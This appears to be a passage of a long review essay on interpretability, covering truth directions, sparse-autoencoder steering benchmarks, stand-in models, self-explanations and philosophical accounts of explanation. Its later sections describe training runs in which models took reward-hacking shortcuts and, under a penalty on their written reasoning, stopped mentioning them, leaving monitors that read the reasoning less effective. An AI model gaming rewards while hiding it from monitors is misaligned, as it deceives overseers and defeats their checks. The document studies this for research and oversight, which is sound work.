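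The comparison puts the regression at a slight disadvantage because the scaling prevents its step from being longer than the mean-difference step. A longer step might have had a larger effect. In the two-number example, doubling the regression step to (2, −2) changes both answers, but it also moves the states further from any that a statement would produce.

We can also apply the Ramsey-style test to the two-number example. An observer can accept the rule "if the regression reading is positive, the model answers 'true'", because it holds for every statement. Supposing a positive reading then restores the observer's belief that the model answers "true", and the same holds for the mean-difference reading. The test therefore doesn't distinguish the two directions, although steering does.

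### What truth directions track

Later work has mostly tested how well truth directions generalize to new statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models and reported mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes classified statements like "The city of Paris is in France" as true or false almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes systematically reversed true and false for negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

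Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar reversal in early layers and suggested that the model may first compute something like whether the city and the country are closely associated. A close association goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. By the middle layers, Poulis and colleagues' probes classified both kinds of statement correctly.

Probes still transferred poorly to harder statements. A probe trained to judge how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. The truth direction also depended on wording. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement.

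Researchers disagree about how serious the negation problem is. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that it depended more on the model than on the probe. Poulis and colleagues report that Bao and Zhang's team found that truth directions carried over well to simple logical variations but less well to general question answering. Bao and Zhang's team counted any score above 0.5 on negated statements as a success, which is a low standard.

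A probe for truth could also succeed by relying only on clues in the wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, revisited four well-known probing studies, one of them on truth, and compared their scores with what one could predict from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, while the text largely explained others. Still, a model could plausibly learn to separate true from false statements because doing so helps it predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* studies a simple setting where this helps because true statements tend to appear with other true ones. A model that learned the distinction for this reason would be using it, at least when predicting that kind of text. Neither Garg nor Poulis and colleagues tested whether their models' outputs depend on the directions.

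### Scoring a description of a feature

Marks and Tegmark started with a concept and looked for a direction that represents it. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of features without labels, and researchers then have to work out what each one represents.

Each feature has two directions. The encoder uses one to calculate how active the feature is in a state. The decoder uses the other to rebuild the state, adding more of that direction when the feature is more active. To steer, researchers usually raise the feature's activity and pass the altered state on to the rest of the model. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat the decoder's direction as the better representation of the concept, because weights that are good for detecting a signal may also reflect other things. The regression direction in the two-number example has the same problem.

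Since nobody can describe thousands of features by hand, researchers show a language model some passages in which a feature is active and ask it for a description. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, explain three ways of scoring the result:

- In *simulation*, a language model uses the description to predict how active the feature is on each word. The score reflects the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.
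- In *detection*, the model has to pick out the passages in which the feature is active.
- In *fuzzing*, some words in each passage have marks around them, and the model has to judge whether these are words on which the feature is active.

All three compare the description with the feature's activity, without using the output of the model under study. In the circuit where nothing uses D1, the description "the first pair matches" would still get a perfect score. Joshi and colleagues therefore place description scores at association, the lowest of Pearl's three levels.

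Heap and colleagues tested whether fuzzing scores differ between trained and random models. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the smallest models showed a clearer gap. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each word got a new random vector every time it appeared.

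In the random networks, however, features tended to be active on a single word or a few words, whereas features in the later layers of the trained models were active on a wider variety of words. A description such as "the word *school*" can predict a feature's activity very well, but such a feature can be found even in an untrained network, because information about the input word still passes through it. The random networks also predicted text very badly, so they had no successful behaviour to explain.

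### Scoring detection and steering separately

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in two of Google's Gemma-2 models, using 500 concepts at each of four layers. Most methods had 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. The detection test included deliberately difficult passages that used a related word in a different sense.

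For steering, a language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to measure the result.

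| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The first three methods were statistically tied at detection, but their steering scores ranged from about 0.1 to more than 0.5. The linear probe is a logistic regression, so the first two rows repeat Marks and Tegmark's comparison with many more concepts and newer models. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction jointly for detection and steering.

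Prompting, which for steering means adding an instruction to the input, did best by a wide margin. The next-best method, a form of fine-tuning, scored 0.741.

Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. The word-count classifier is an even clearer case of prediction without explanation, because it detected concepts almost as well as the probe from the text alone.

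A direction can affect the output and still get a low steering score, because steering with it might fill the response with the concept but ruin the grammar. The results therefore show only that detection is a poor guide to *useful* control.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that many sparse-autoencoder features steer badly because they mainly track the input. To test this, they gave each feature two scores, both based on a list of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). They produced the list by applying the model's final step directly to the feature's decoder direction. The list is a rough guide to what the feature would make the model write.

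The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear on its list. To get the *output score*, the researchers give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience," and greatly increase the feature's activity. They find the listed token that the model now ranks highest, and calculate

(1 − rank / size of vocabulary) × probability

The output score is the amount by which this figure rises as a result of the intervention.

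One feature in layer 8 responded to "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Moderate steering with it didn't make the model mention the concept, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. The words listed for it were forms of "hair", and steering with it produced a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

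Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models. Input scores tended to be high in the first half of the layers, and output scores tended to be high in the last third. Both scores were low in the middle layers. Most features scored close to zero on at least one measure, and a few scored high on both.

The split is probably less sharp than these scores suggest. The "hair" feature must have been active on something in the input other than the tokens in its list. A feature that responds to an abstract pattern, such as sarcasm, could track that pattern very well and still get an input score of zero. So the scores are stronger evidence for the claim that many good detectors have little direct effect on the next word than for the claim that features with large effects detect nothing.

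Using only features with high output scores improved steering on AxBench. In layer 20 of the larger model, Arad and colleagues got a steering score of 0.293 without selecting features and 0.546 with selection, about 1.9 times as high. In layer 31, selection raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470, or about 1.2 times. Wu and colleagues had reported only 0.191 for layer 20, but the difference between that and 0.293 isn't due to selection, because Arad and colleagues got 0.293 by repeating the test without it.

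More recently, however, Jørgensen and Hansen found to their surprise that good detectors of a concept often steered well too. They matched features to tags that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had given their posts, such as "baseball", and kept the features whose activity best predicted a tag. On several of the site's forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, though less well overall than prompting. The researchers also filtered features by output score, but leaving out that filter made only a modest difference.

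Two choices in their method may help explain this. They tuned its settings to improve steering on seven of the eleven forums, so steering results influenced the selection even without the filter. They did, however, hold back the other four forums and one of the two layers for testing. They also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, whereas AxBench gave every method a fixed list of concepts, including any that the autoencoder represented badly.

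Features that correlate strongly with a well-chosen label may be reasonable candidates for steering, but the correlation isn't reliable enough to replace intervening on them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, taking the features most correlated with a behaviour was not the best choice.

### Sixteen names in GPT-2

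Munigety (2026) proposes a five-stage procedure in *From Correlation to Cause*. Researchers first state what they are looking for and what would count as finding it. They then extract candidate features, intervene on them, repeat the tests under changed conditions, and try the features out as monitors.

The test case was Makelov and colleagues' task, in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence about two people with the name that appears only once. Copying the output of a single component in layer 9 from one run to another accounted for the whole difference between the runs. This confirmed earlier research on how the model does the task.

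Munigety then trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's state in that layer. For each of the 16 names in the test, at least one feature was very active when the name was the right answer and much less active when it was the repeated name. This evidence alone does not show that the features explain the model's choice of name.

Ablation showed that these features contribute only partly to the model's output. Removing one feature reduced the model's preference for the corresponding name by about 0.7 on average, from about 3.7, and hardly affected other names. These figures are differences between logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. After the 15 most selective features were removed together, the average preference was still 3.33 and the model got 98.4% of the sentences right. The model evidently has other ways of carrying the same information, like the duplicated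 units in the small network.

Among ten features, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56 between selectivity and effect. This is suggestive at most, because without two extremely selective features, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only about −0.24.

In the fourth stage, Munigety reworded the sentences. The features remained almost as active as before, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89, measured separately on the original sentences, to 0.42. For the name "Sid", the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08. The component in layer 9 remained nearly as important as before. A feature can therefore keep detecting the same thing in new conditions while its influence on the output largely disappears.

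As monitors, the features perfectly distinguished sentences in which a name was the right answer from sentences that didn't contain the name, even after the rewording. But a simple search for the name would also pass this test. A test of whether a monitor tracks the model's answer would also need sentences in which the name appears but is the wrong answer.

### Steering with a direction the model doesn't normally use

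Changing a model's activations along a direction can change its output even if that direction plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour. Makelov and colleagues' number-copying network, for example, had a dormant value that affected the output only when a researcher changed it.

Suppose each state in the example of true and false statements has a third number that is 0 for every statement, and the later layers add it to the first number before checking whether the total is positive. Setting the third number to 2 makes the model answer "true" to every false statement. This direction steers the output, but because the third number is 0 for every statement unless we change it, it can't detect which statements are true or explain why the model normally answers "true" to one and "false" to another.

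Under the causal account's bare definition, the third number is a causal feature, because changing it changes the output. In a narrow sense it helps explain a single "false" answer, since the answer would have been different if the number had been 2. But to explain a pattern of answers, a feature must also vary between statements, and the third number is 0 for all of them. The Ramsey-style test, if we again extend it, gives a sensible result more simply, because someone who knows that the number is always 0 can't use it to infer which answer the model gave.

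Strong steering may also put a model in a state that no text would produce. Arad and colleagues, for example, calculated output scores by adding ten times the activity of the most active feature. In AxBench, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions with every method. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage", although they think it can still confirm what a feature represents. Marks and Tegmark's interventions are better evidence about ordinary behaviour because they are no larger than the average difference between the model's activations on true and false statements.

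Even a gentle and successful intervention is limited evidence. In Joshi and colleagues' example of refusals, it doesn't show that the effect will extend to new attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

Marks and Tegmark may have found a real example of a direction that changes a model's output without being the one the model uses. They trained probes on ordinary text ending in either a likely or an unlikely word, with no truth labels. These probes did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements. Yet in the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction given by the mean difference between likely and unlikely text had an effect of 0.70 on false translations and 0.54 on true ones, more than the direction from the full set of number comparisons.

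This could mean that the model's answers depend partly on how likely a statement sounds. Or pushing towards "likely" may also happen to push towards "true". The steering test can't separate these possibilities, because truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish translations. Repeating the test on statements that are true but sound unlikely would be more informative.

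## Stand-in models and self-explanations: judging an explanation by how well it predicts

Researchers often judge two other kinds of explanation mainly by how well they predict a model's outputs. One is a stand-in model, a simpler model built to reproduce what another model does. The other is a language model's own explanation of its answers.

### Fitting and scoring a stand-in

To build a stand-in for the lender's model, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand applications, records its decisions, and trains something readable, such as a short decision tree, to reproduce them. It doesn't matter whether the applicants would have repaid, because the tree is meant to copy the model, including its mistakes. The tree's score, often called *fidelity*, is the share of new applications on which it agrees with the model. In the original loan example, a tree that used only postcodes would score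 80%.

A stand-in can also cover just a small region of a model's inputs. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) describes how the popular method LIME approximates a model near one particular input with a simpler model, then lists the features that matter most in the simpler model. The weights in the list come from the stand-in, so they describe the original only if both models respond to those features in the same way.

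Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a match in outputs behavioural faithfulness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that some researchers simply call it faithfulness. Müller, Toborek and colleagues call it external fidelity in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*. Their term for also matching the model's reasoning is internal fidelity, which is what "faithful" means here.

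### A stand-in that memorises

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a stand-in called a *transcoder* can match outputs while computing them differently. A transcoder is a network that predicts a layer's output from its input using only a few active features at a time. A sparse autoencoder only has to describe a model's state, but a transcoder replaces a calculation, and different calculations can give the same result. Olah, who works at Anthropic, admits underestimating this difference when transcoders appeared in 2024.

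The model in the example takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU replaces a negative number with zero, so for −0.6 the two terms are 0 and 0.6. The model handles every number in the list separately. A transcoder that Olah trained on random lists learned almost exactly this solution, with one feature for the positive part of each number and one for the negative part.

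Olah then made one list, p, appear again and again, in about 5% of the data. It has 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now developed an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

Here p · x is the sum of the first three numbers, and λ and b are constants that the transcoder learns. The feature recognises p and produces the whole answer at once. Training encourages this because it penalises active features, and the penalty is smaller for one than for three. The ordinary features for the first three numbers shifted so that they no longer responded to p.

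To see the difference, suppose that λ is 1 and b is 2, and that the transcoder's other features stay silent near p. (These values are invented to keep the sums easy.)

| First three inputs | Model's output | Stand-in's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |

The stand-in matches the model's outputs on p perfectly. As an explanation, it would suggest that the second output is 1 because the first three inputs together form a familiar pattern, but in the model the second output depends only on the second input. The same stand-in would be a good explanation of a different model that had memorised p, and Olah thinks it very likely that real models memorise some of their data. The stand-in and its score on p are therefore not enough to tell whether the explanation is right.

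Olah's proposed remedy compares how the two networks respond to small changes. The *Jacobian* of a network is a grid that records how much each output moves when each input moves slightly. For the first three numbers near p, the model's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the stand-in's, with the values above, has a 1 in all nine places. Olah added a penalty to the transcoder's training equal to the squared difference between the two grids:

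‖J(model) − J(stand-in)‖²

This removed the memorised feature, although the ordinary features for the three numbers were still slightly off. The remedy adds a causal test to a predictive one, since a Jacobian describes how the output would change if someone changed an input. It can still fail, because a transcoder can develop features that have large weights but are barely active, which improves its Jacobian without changing much else.

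Olah describes the work as very preliminary, and an ordinary transcoder can differ only so much from the model's own computation, because it has to reproduce the model's real state after a single layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to have the same contents in memory after every step would probably have to be the same program.

*Cross-layer* transcoders have more freedom, because their features can contribute directly to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a small model that takes true-or-false inputs and whose workings are known. The transcoders could replace a calculation of several successive steps with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same behaviour. In the earlier task about pairs of objects, this would be like replacing the three-step comparison with a list of the eight input patterns for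 which the answer is "alike". The list is right for all 16 inputs made of 0s and 1s, but it leaves out the two comparisons and doesn't show what the answer would be for an input such as 3, 0, 1, 0.

Training a model to be simple may not avoid the problem. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* re-examines language models in which all but a small fraction of the connections are zero. Researchers had extracted small circuits that accounted for these models' performance on narrow tasks. The replication reproduced the main results but also found evidence that the circuits don't follow the models' computations.

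A stand-in that works differently from the original model is most likely to fail on unfamiliar data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman and colleagues trained language models on balanced brackets and on computer code, then simplified the models' internal states. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on data like the training data than on tests that required the models to generalise. A researcher who checked only familiar data would have overestimated how well the simplified version described the model.

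### A theory that only has to fit

One could reply that a scientific theory doesn't need more than a good fit either. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a view of this kind, *constructive empiricism*, in 1980. A theory may describe atoms or fields that nobody can see, but on this view it succeeds if it is *empirically adequate*, meaning that it fits whatever can be observed. Accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to use it. Scientists choosing between two adequate theories may take the more useful one, on grounds that van Fraassen calls pragmatic virtues.

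Müller and colleagues apply this to AI models. They treat a stand-in as a theory of a black box and turn empirical adequacy into three criteria:

- *Consistency*: the theory agrees with every output observed so far.
- *Predictive performance*: it also does well enough on new inputs, by whatever standard the user sets.
- *Adaptability*: an algorithm can revise it when a new observation contradicts it.

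Their own method builds a theory out of boxes. Each box is a rule of the form "if feature 3 is between these two values and feature 6 is between those two, the network answers class 2". Boxes never extend beyond the observed values. If a new observation falls into a box with the wrong label, the algorithm breaks that box up and rebuilds it from the observations inside it.

The three criteria alone would admit some bad explanations. If x1 and x2 always agree, someone could explain the model that copies x1 with the rule that the output is 1 whenever x2 is 1. This rule fits every observation, predicts every new one, and would be easy to revise if the inputs ever differed, so it meets the criteria as well as the true explanation does.

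Müller and colleagues see no reason to think that a decision tree fitted to a network's outputs reflects how the network works, since several different functions can approximate it equally well. They therefore run an attribution method, which scores how much each feature contributed to an output, and restrict each box to the features with the highest scores. But attribution methods often give conflicting results. For the model that copies x1, Shapley values calculated by intervention would exclude x2, while those calculated by conditioning would include it.

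The choice matters in practice. One of their networks sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes from seven measurements. It is right only 64% of the time, but the theory has to match the network's outputs, including the wrong ones. The table shows theories of this network built with two attribution methods, LIME and Integrated Gradients.

| Attribution method | Most features a rule may use | Agreement with the network on new cases | Sets of features | Boxes |
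|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 87% | 18 | 72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 84% | 62 | 99 |
| LIME | 2 | 91% | 6 | 74 |
| LIME | 4 | 98% | 12 | 13 |

Müller and colleagues say that the best attribution method is whichever is most practical, and they count internal fidelity as a pragmatic virtue. LIME found no supporting features in 56% of cases for a network trained on breast cancer data, so they point out that a user is free to switch to Integrated Gradients. The scores are also less predictive than they look, because placing a new abalone in a box requires running the attribution method on the network. Someone without access to the network therefore could not use the boxes to forecast its answer.

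This approach suits a user who wants a compact summary of a network's behaviour, but not an applicant who wants to know why a lender rejected them. Two acceptable theories might name different features, and the lender could choose the more convenient one.

There is also a problem on van Fraassen's own terms. Müller and colleagues say that a black box's true reasoning is unobservable, but this is true only for outsiders. A developer can record every value inside the network, overwrite any of them and observe the results. An empirically adequate theory has to fit these results too, because it must fit everything observable, including the results of experiments nobody has run. A stand-in is therefore not empirically adequate if it makes claims about the network's internal steps that fail under intervention. If it makes no such claims, it may well be adequate, but it doesn't describe how the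 network produces its output.

### Putting explanations to the test

Boge and Mosig want more from an explanation than a good fit. They argue that methods for explaining AI can lead to real scientific understanding as part of a wider investigation, but only if researchers make the resulting explanations testable, as they would any other scientific explanation.

They illustrate the value of explanation with scurvy. In the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind showed by experiment that lemons cured it, and from the 1790s the British navy gave sailors a daily ration. Yet for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. People had boiled the juice, stored it in copper tubes or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. People were also puzzled that guinea pigs got scurvy when most animals didn't. Identifying vitamin C in the 1930s explained the failures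 and led to cheap synthetic supplies.

Lind had intervened, so he had more than a correlation. But his causal claim, that lemons cure scurvy, held only under conditions nobody had spelled out. Findings about models can fail in the same way. For example, rewording the sentences weakened the effect of removing Munigety's name features.

Like Ray, Boge and Mosig separate explaining a model from explaining the world. LIME might help with either. Someone who already trusts a model's predictions can use LIME to find patterns in the data that point to a mechanism in the world. Both kinds of explanation differ from predicting well. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, solved a prediction problem that had been open for half a century, but Boge and Mosig doubt that it helps much in understanding why proteins fold as they do.

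Particle physicists have tested what information a neural network uses without examining its internals. They suspected that a network trained to pick out interesting events had learned to compute certain physical quantities. When they supplied those quantities as extra inputs, the network hardly improved. When they statistically removed the information from the data, its performance fell sharply. These results were good evidence that the network relied on the information, although they didn't show how.

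Researchers can test a stand-in model in a similar way. In a well-known example, LIME's output suggested that a model distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If so, pasting snow behind a husky should make the model classify it as a wolf. This tests a prediction about what happens when someone changes the supposed cause and leaves the dog unchanged, so it is stricter than Hempel's requirement that an explanation could have served as a prediction.

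### Predicting answers to altered questions

A language model can explain its own output in words. One way to grade such an explanation is by its *counterfactual simulatability*, or how much it helps a reader predict the model's answers to altered versions of a question.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues introduced a test of this kind. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If the model says they can't, its explanation has misled the reader. The researchers measured an explanation's *precision*, which is how often such expectations match the model's answers, and its *generality*, which is how varied the questions it applies to are. Models' explanations had low precision, even GPT-4's, and explanations that people found more plausible were not more precise.

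This is a better test than agreement on ordinary inputs because someone has to alter the question and run the model again, but how much better depends on the alterations. Suppose a language model decides the 1,000 loan applications from the first section. It receives the postcodes but ignores them, and makes the same decisions as before. When asked for its reasons, it cites the postcode. A reader who believes that explanation will predict "rejected" for the cheap district and "accepted" for the expensive one.

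| Test questions | Reader's predictions that are right |
|---|---|
| 1,000 new applicants with the same mix of incomes and postcodes | 800 |
| The original 1,000 applicants, with only the postcode switched | 200 |

On new applicants, the false explanation raises the reader's score from the 50% or so expected by guessing to 80%. When only the postcode changes, the reader wrongly expects 400 of the rejected applicants to be accepted and 400 of the accepted ones to be rejected. So an explanation that names a merely predictive feature can look helpful or badly misleading, depending on how the questions are altered. A test of whether an explanation is faithful has to change the features it names without also changing everything that usually goes with them.

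An explanation with low simulatability may still be true. A complete record of every multiplication inside the model, for example, would be entirely faithful, but no reader could use it. High simulatability doesn't prove faithfulness either, even with good altered questions, because a model might correctly describe the pattern in its answers but be wrong about the steps that led to them.

For reasoning that a model writes out *before* it answers, a more direct test is possible, because the later text can depend on the earlier text. Ye, Loffgren and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt individual steps of the written reasoning and measure how far the model's confidence in its answer drops. If corrupting a step makes no difference, that step may have been written for show. (As with ablation, it might also have a backup elsewhere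 in the text.)

### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

Companies also monitor models by reading their written reasoning. During training, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended, and it often mentions the shortcut in its reasoning. Such a mention is a feature that predicts the model's use of the shortcut.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the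 solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages are shares of the shortcuts, not of all the model's solutions. Assuming the number of shortcuts grew by 26%, as the signs of them did, the change looks roughly like this.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
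| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Unmentioned shortcuts would then have become about four times as common. Someone who looked for shortcuts by reading the model's written reasoning would have caught 89% of them at first and 64% at the end, and might have concluded from the cleaner reasoning that it was behaving better.

Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the penalty. This is evidence that the penalty caused the decline, but it is only one comparison, and some of the decline might reflect new wording that the search for shortcut-related terms missed.

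In this run, the model took shortcuts more often when a penalty suppressed its writing about them. If it had needed to write about a shortcut in order to take it, the penalty should have made shortcuts less common. The run therefore gives some evidence that at least some of the mentions predicted shortcuts without causing them, so suppressing those mentions only removed a warning.

But we can't conclude that the mentions never had any effect, because training changes the model. Writing "I could just copy the expected answer" may at first have helped the model copy it, and the model may then have learned to copy without writing this. Causal features can also lose their influence through training, but if the model has no substitute for a cause, removing it changes the output. Training can remove a feature that merely accompanies the output without changing the output. A feature is especially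 likely to stop predicting the output when training rewards the model for hiding that feature.

A model's written reasoning can misrepresent its behavior even without a direct penalty on the wording. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with openly available models that learned to take shortcuts during training. When the researchers added a standard penalty for drifting from the original model, the trained model still took shortcuts, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

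We can extend the Ramsey-style test to the Google run, although the test's creators don't discuss such cases. If an observer believes the rule "if the model mentions a shortcut, it takes one", then supposing the mention restores their belief in the shortcut, so the mention explains it. The reported figures cover shortcuts the model took without mentioning them, not shortcuts it mentioned but didn't take, so they don't contradict this rule even at the end of training. The training undermined the rule a monitor needs, which is "if the model mentions no shortcut, it takes none". The test can therefore still give the same result for the mentions that remain, even as they become a worse guide to what the model does.

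### Whether tracking behaviour is enough

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, gives the most developed philosophical defence of explanations that track a model's behaviour without describing its inner workings. Zerilli defends them only for deciding whether an automated decision was justified.

Zerilli's argument builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which is to predict a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires. We could predict a chess computer's moves by studying its circuits or code, but it is far easier to treat it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win. Dennett holds that if such predictions work, we may say that the system has those beliefs and desires. Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often good enough if it is brief and lets people predict the system's outputs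 much better than chance.

One argument is that we expect no more of people. If a council bans tall buildings, people want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded most of the members, not see scans of their brains. Zerilli sees no general reason to hold a machine to a stricter standard when it takes over a person's job. In the wolf example, such an explanation is enough for us to reject the model's reasoning, because it tells us that the model "believes" snow indicates a wolf, and snow has nothing to do with being a wolf.

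Zerilli accepts that prediction isn't enough, since someone might simulate an agent perfectly and still have no idea why it acted as it did. An explanation must cite factors that were "in fact operative", which Zerilli defines as those from which we could reliably predict the same outcome if events were replayed. This test is too weak, because x2 passes it even though the model doesn't use x2. If we replay the case in which x1 and x2 are both 1, x2 and the output will both be 1 again.

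Zerilli considers a real case with this structure, a model of reoffending that uses criminal history and age but not race. Zerilli writes that an explanation that named race as the reason for a high score would be "in some measure misleading", but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately, because it would reflect the links between race and the features the model uses. It might be valuable to someone studying the pattern of scores, but it would give the wrong answer to a defendant who wants to know whether their own score was justified. The court might conclude that the program had broken the law by using race, instead of asking whether it should use arrest records.

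The wolf example is more convincing because it has causal support. Zerilli describes methods of this kind as varying one feature while holding the others constant, which is an intervention on the input. Describing the finding in terms of the model's beliefs makes it easier to grasp, but the criticism is fair because the snow affects the answer.

Zerilli also accepts that some purposes require a deeper explanation, such as repairing a malfunction or making sense of a surprising correlation. For example, one model linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because doctors treat asthmatic patients more aggressively.

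Critics object that tracking a model's behaviour doesn't reveal its reasons, because it may not have any. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, considers two views of how reasons explain actions. On the first, reasons are states that cause or dispose someone to act, and that involve seeing something as counting in favour of the action. Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's states could be reasons in this sense. On the second, a reason shows what made the decision seem good from the decision-maker's point of view, which requires the decision-maker to have recognisable beliefs and concerns. Graff argues that black-box models don't meet this condition, and recommends thinking of the outputs of explanation methods in other ways, for example as causal explanations. Otherwise people may expect too much of these methods and rely on them too heavily.

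Zerilli could answer that these beliefs are only analogues of human ones, and that the analogy is justified because it makes predictions easier. The explanations would still be useful, but the comparison with people would be weaker, because when a judge gives a reason for a sentence, we take the judge to endorse that reason and to be answerable for it.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* makes a different argument against the comparison. After people state their reasons, they often try to act consistently with them. A manager who says that she promotes people for their results has given herself some motive to do so next time, so her stated reason can become one of the causes of what she does. The explanations that methods such as LIME produce for a model have no such influence on it.

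Zerilli also suggests that we can take the "reasons" of machine-learning systems at face value, since the systems are too simple to have deceptive motives. That was reasonable for the classifiers Zerilli had in mind, which sort images or assign risk scores and don't write about themselves, but it is much less safe for language models. In Google's run, the model's written reasoning became a worse guide to its shortcuts, which could have happened without any motive to deceive.
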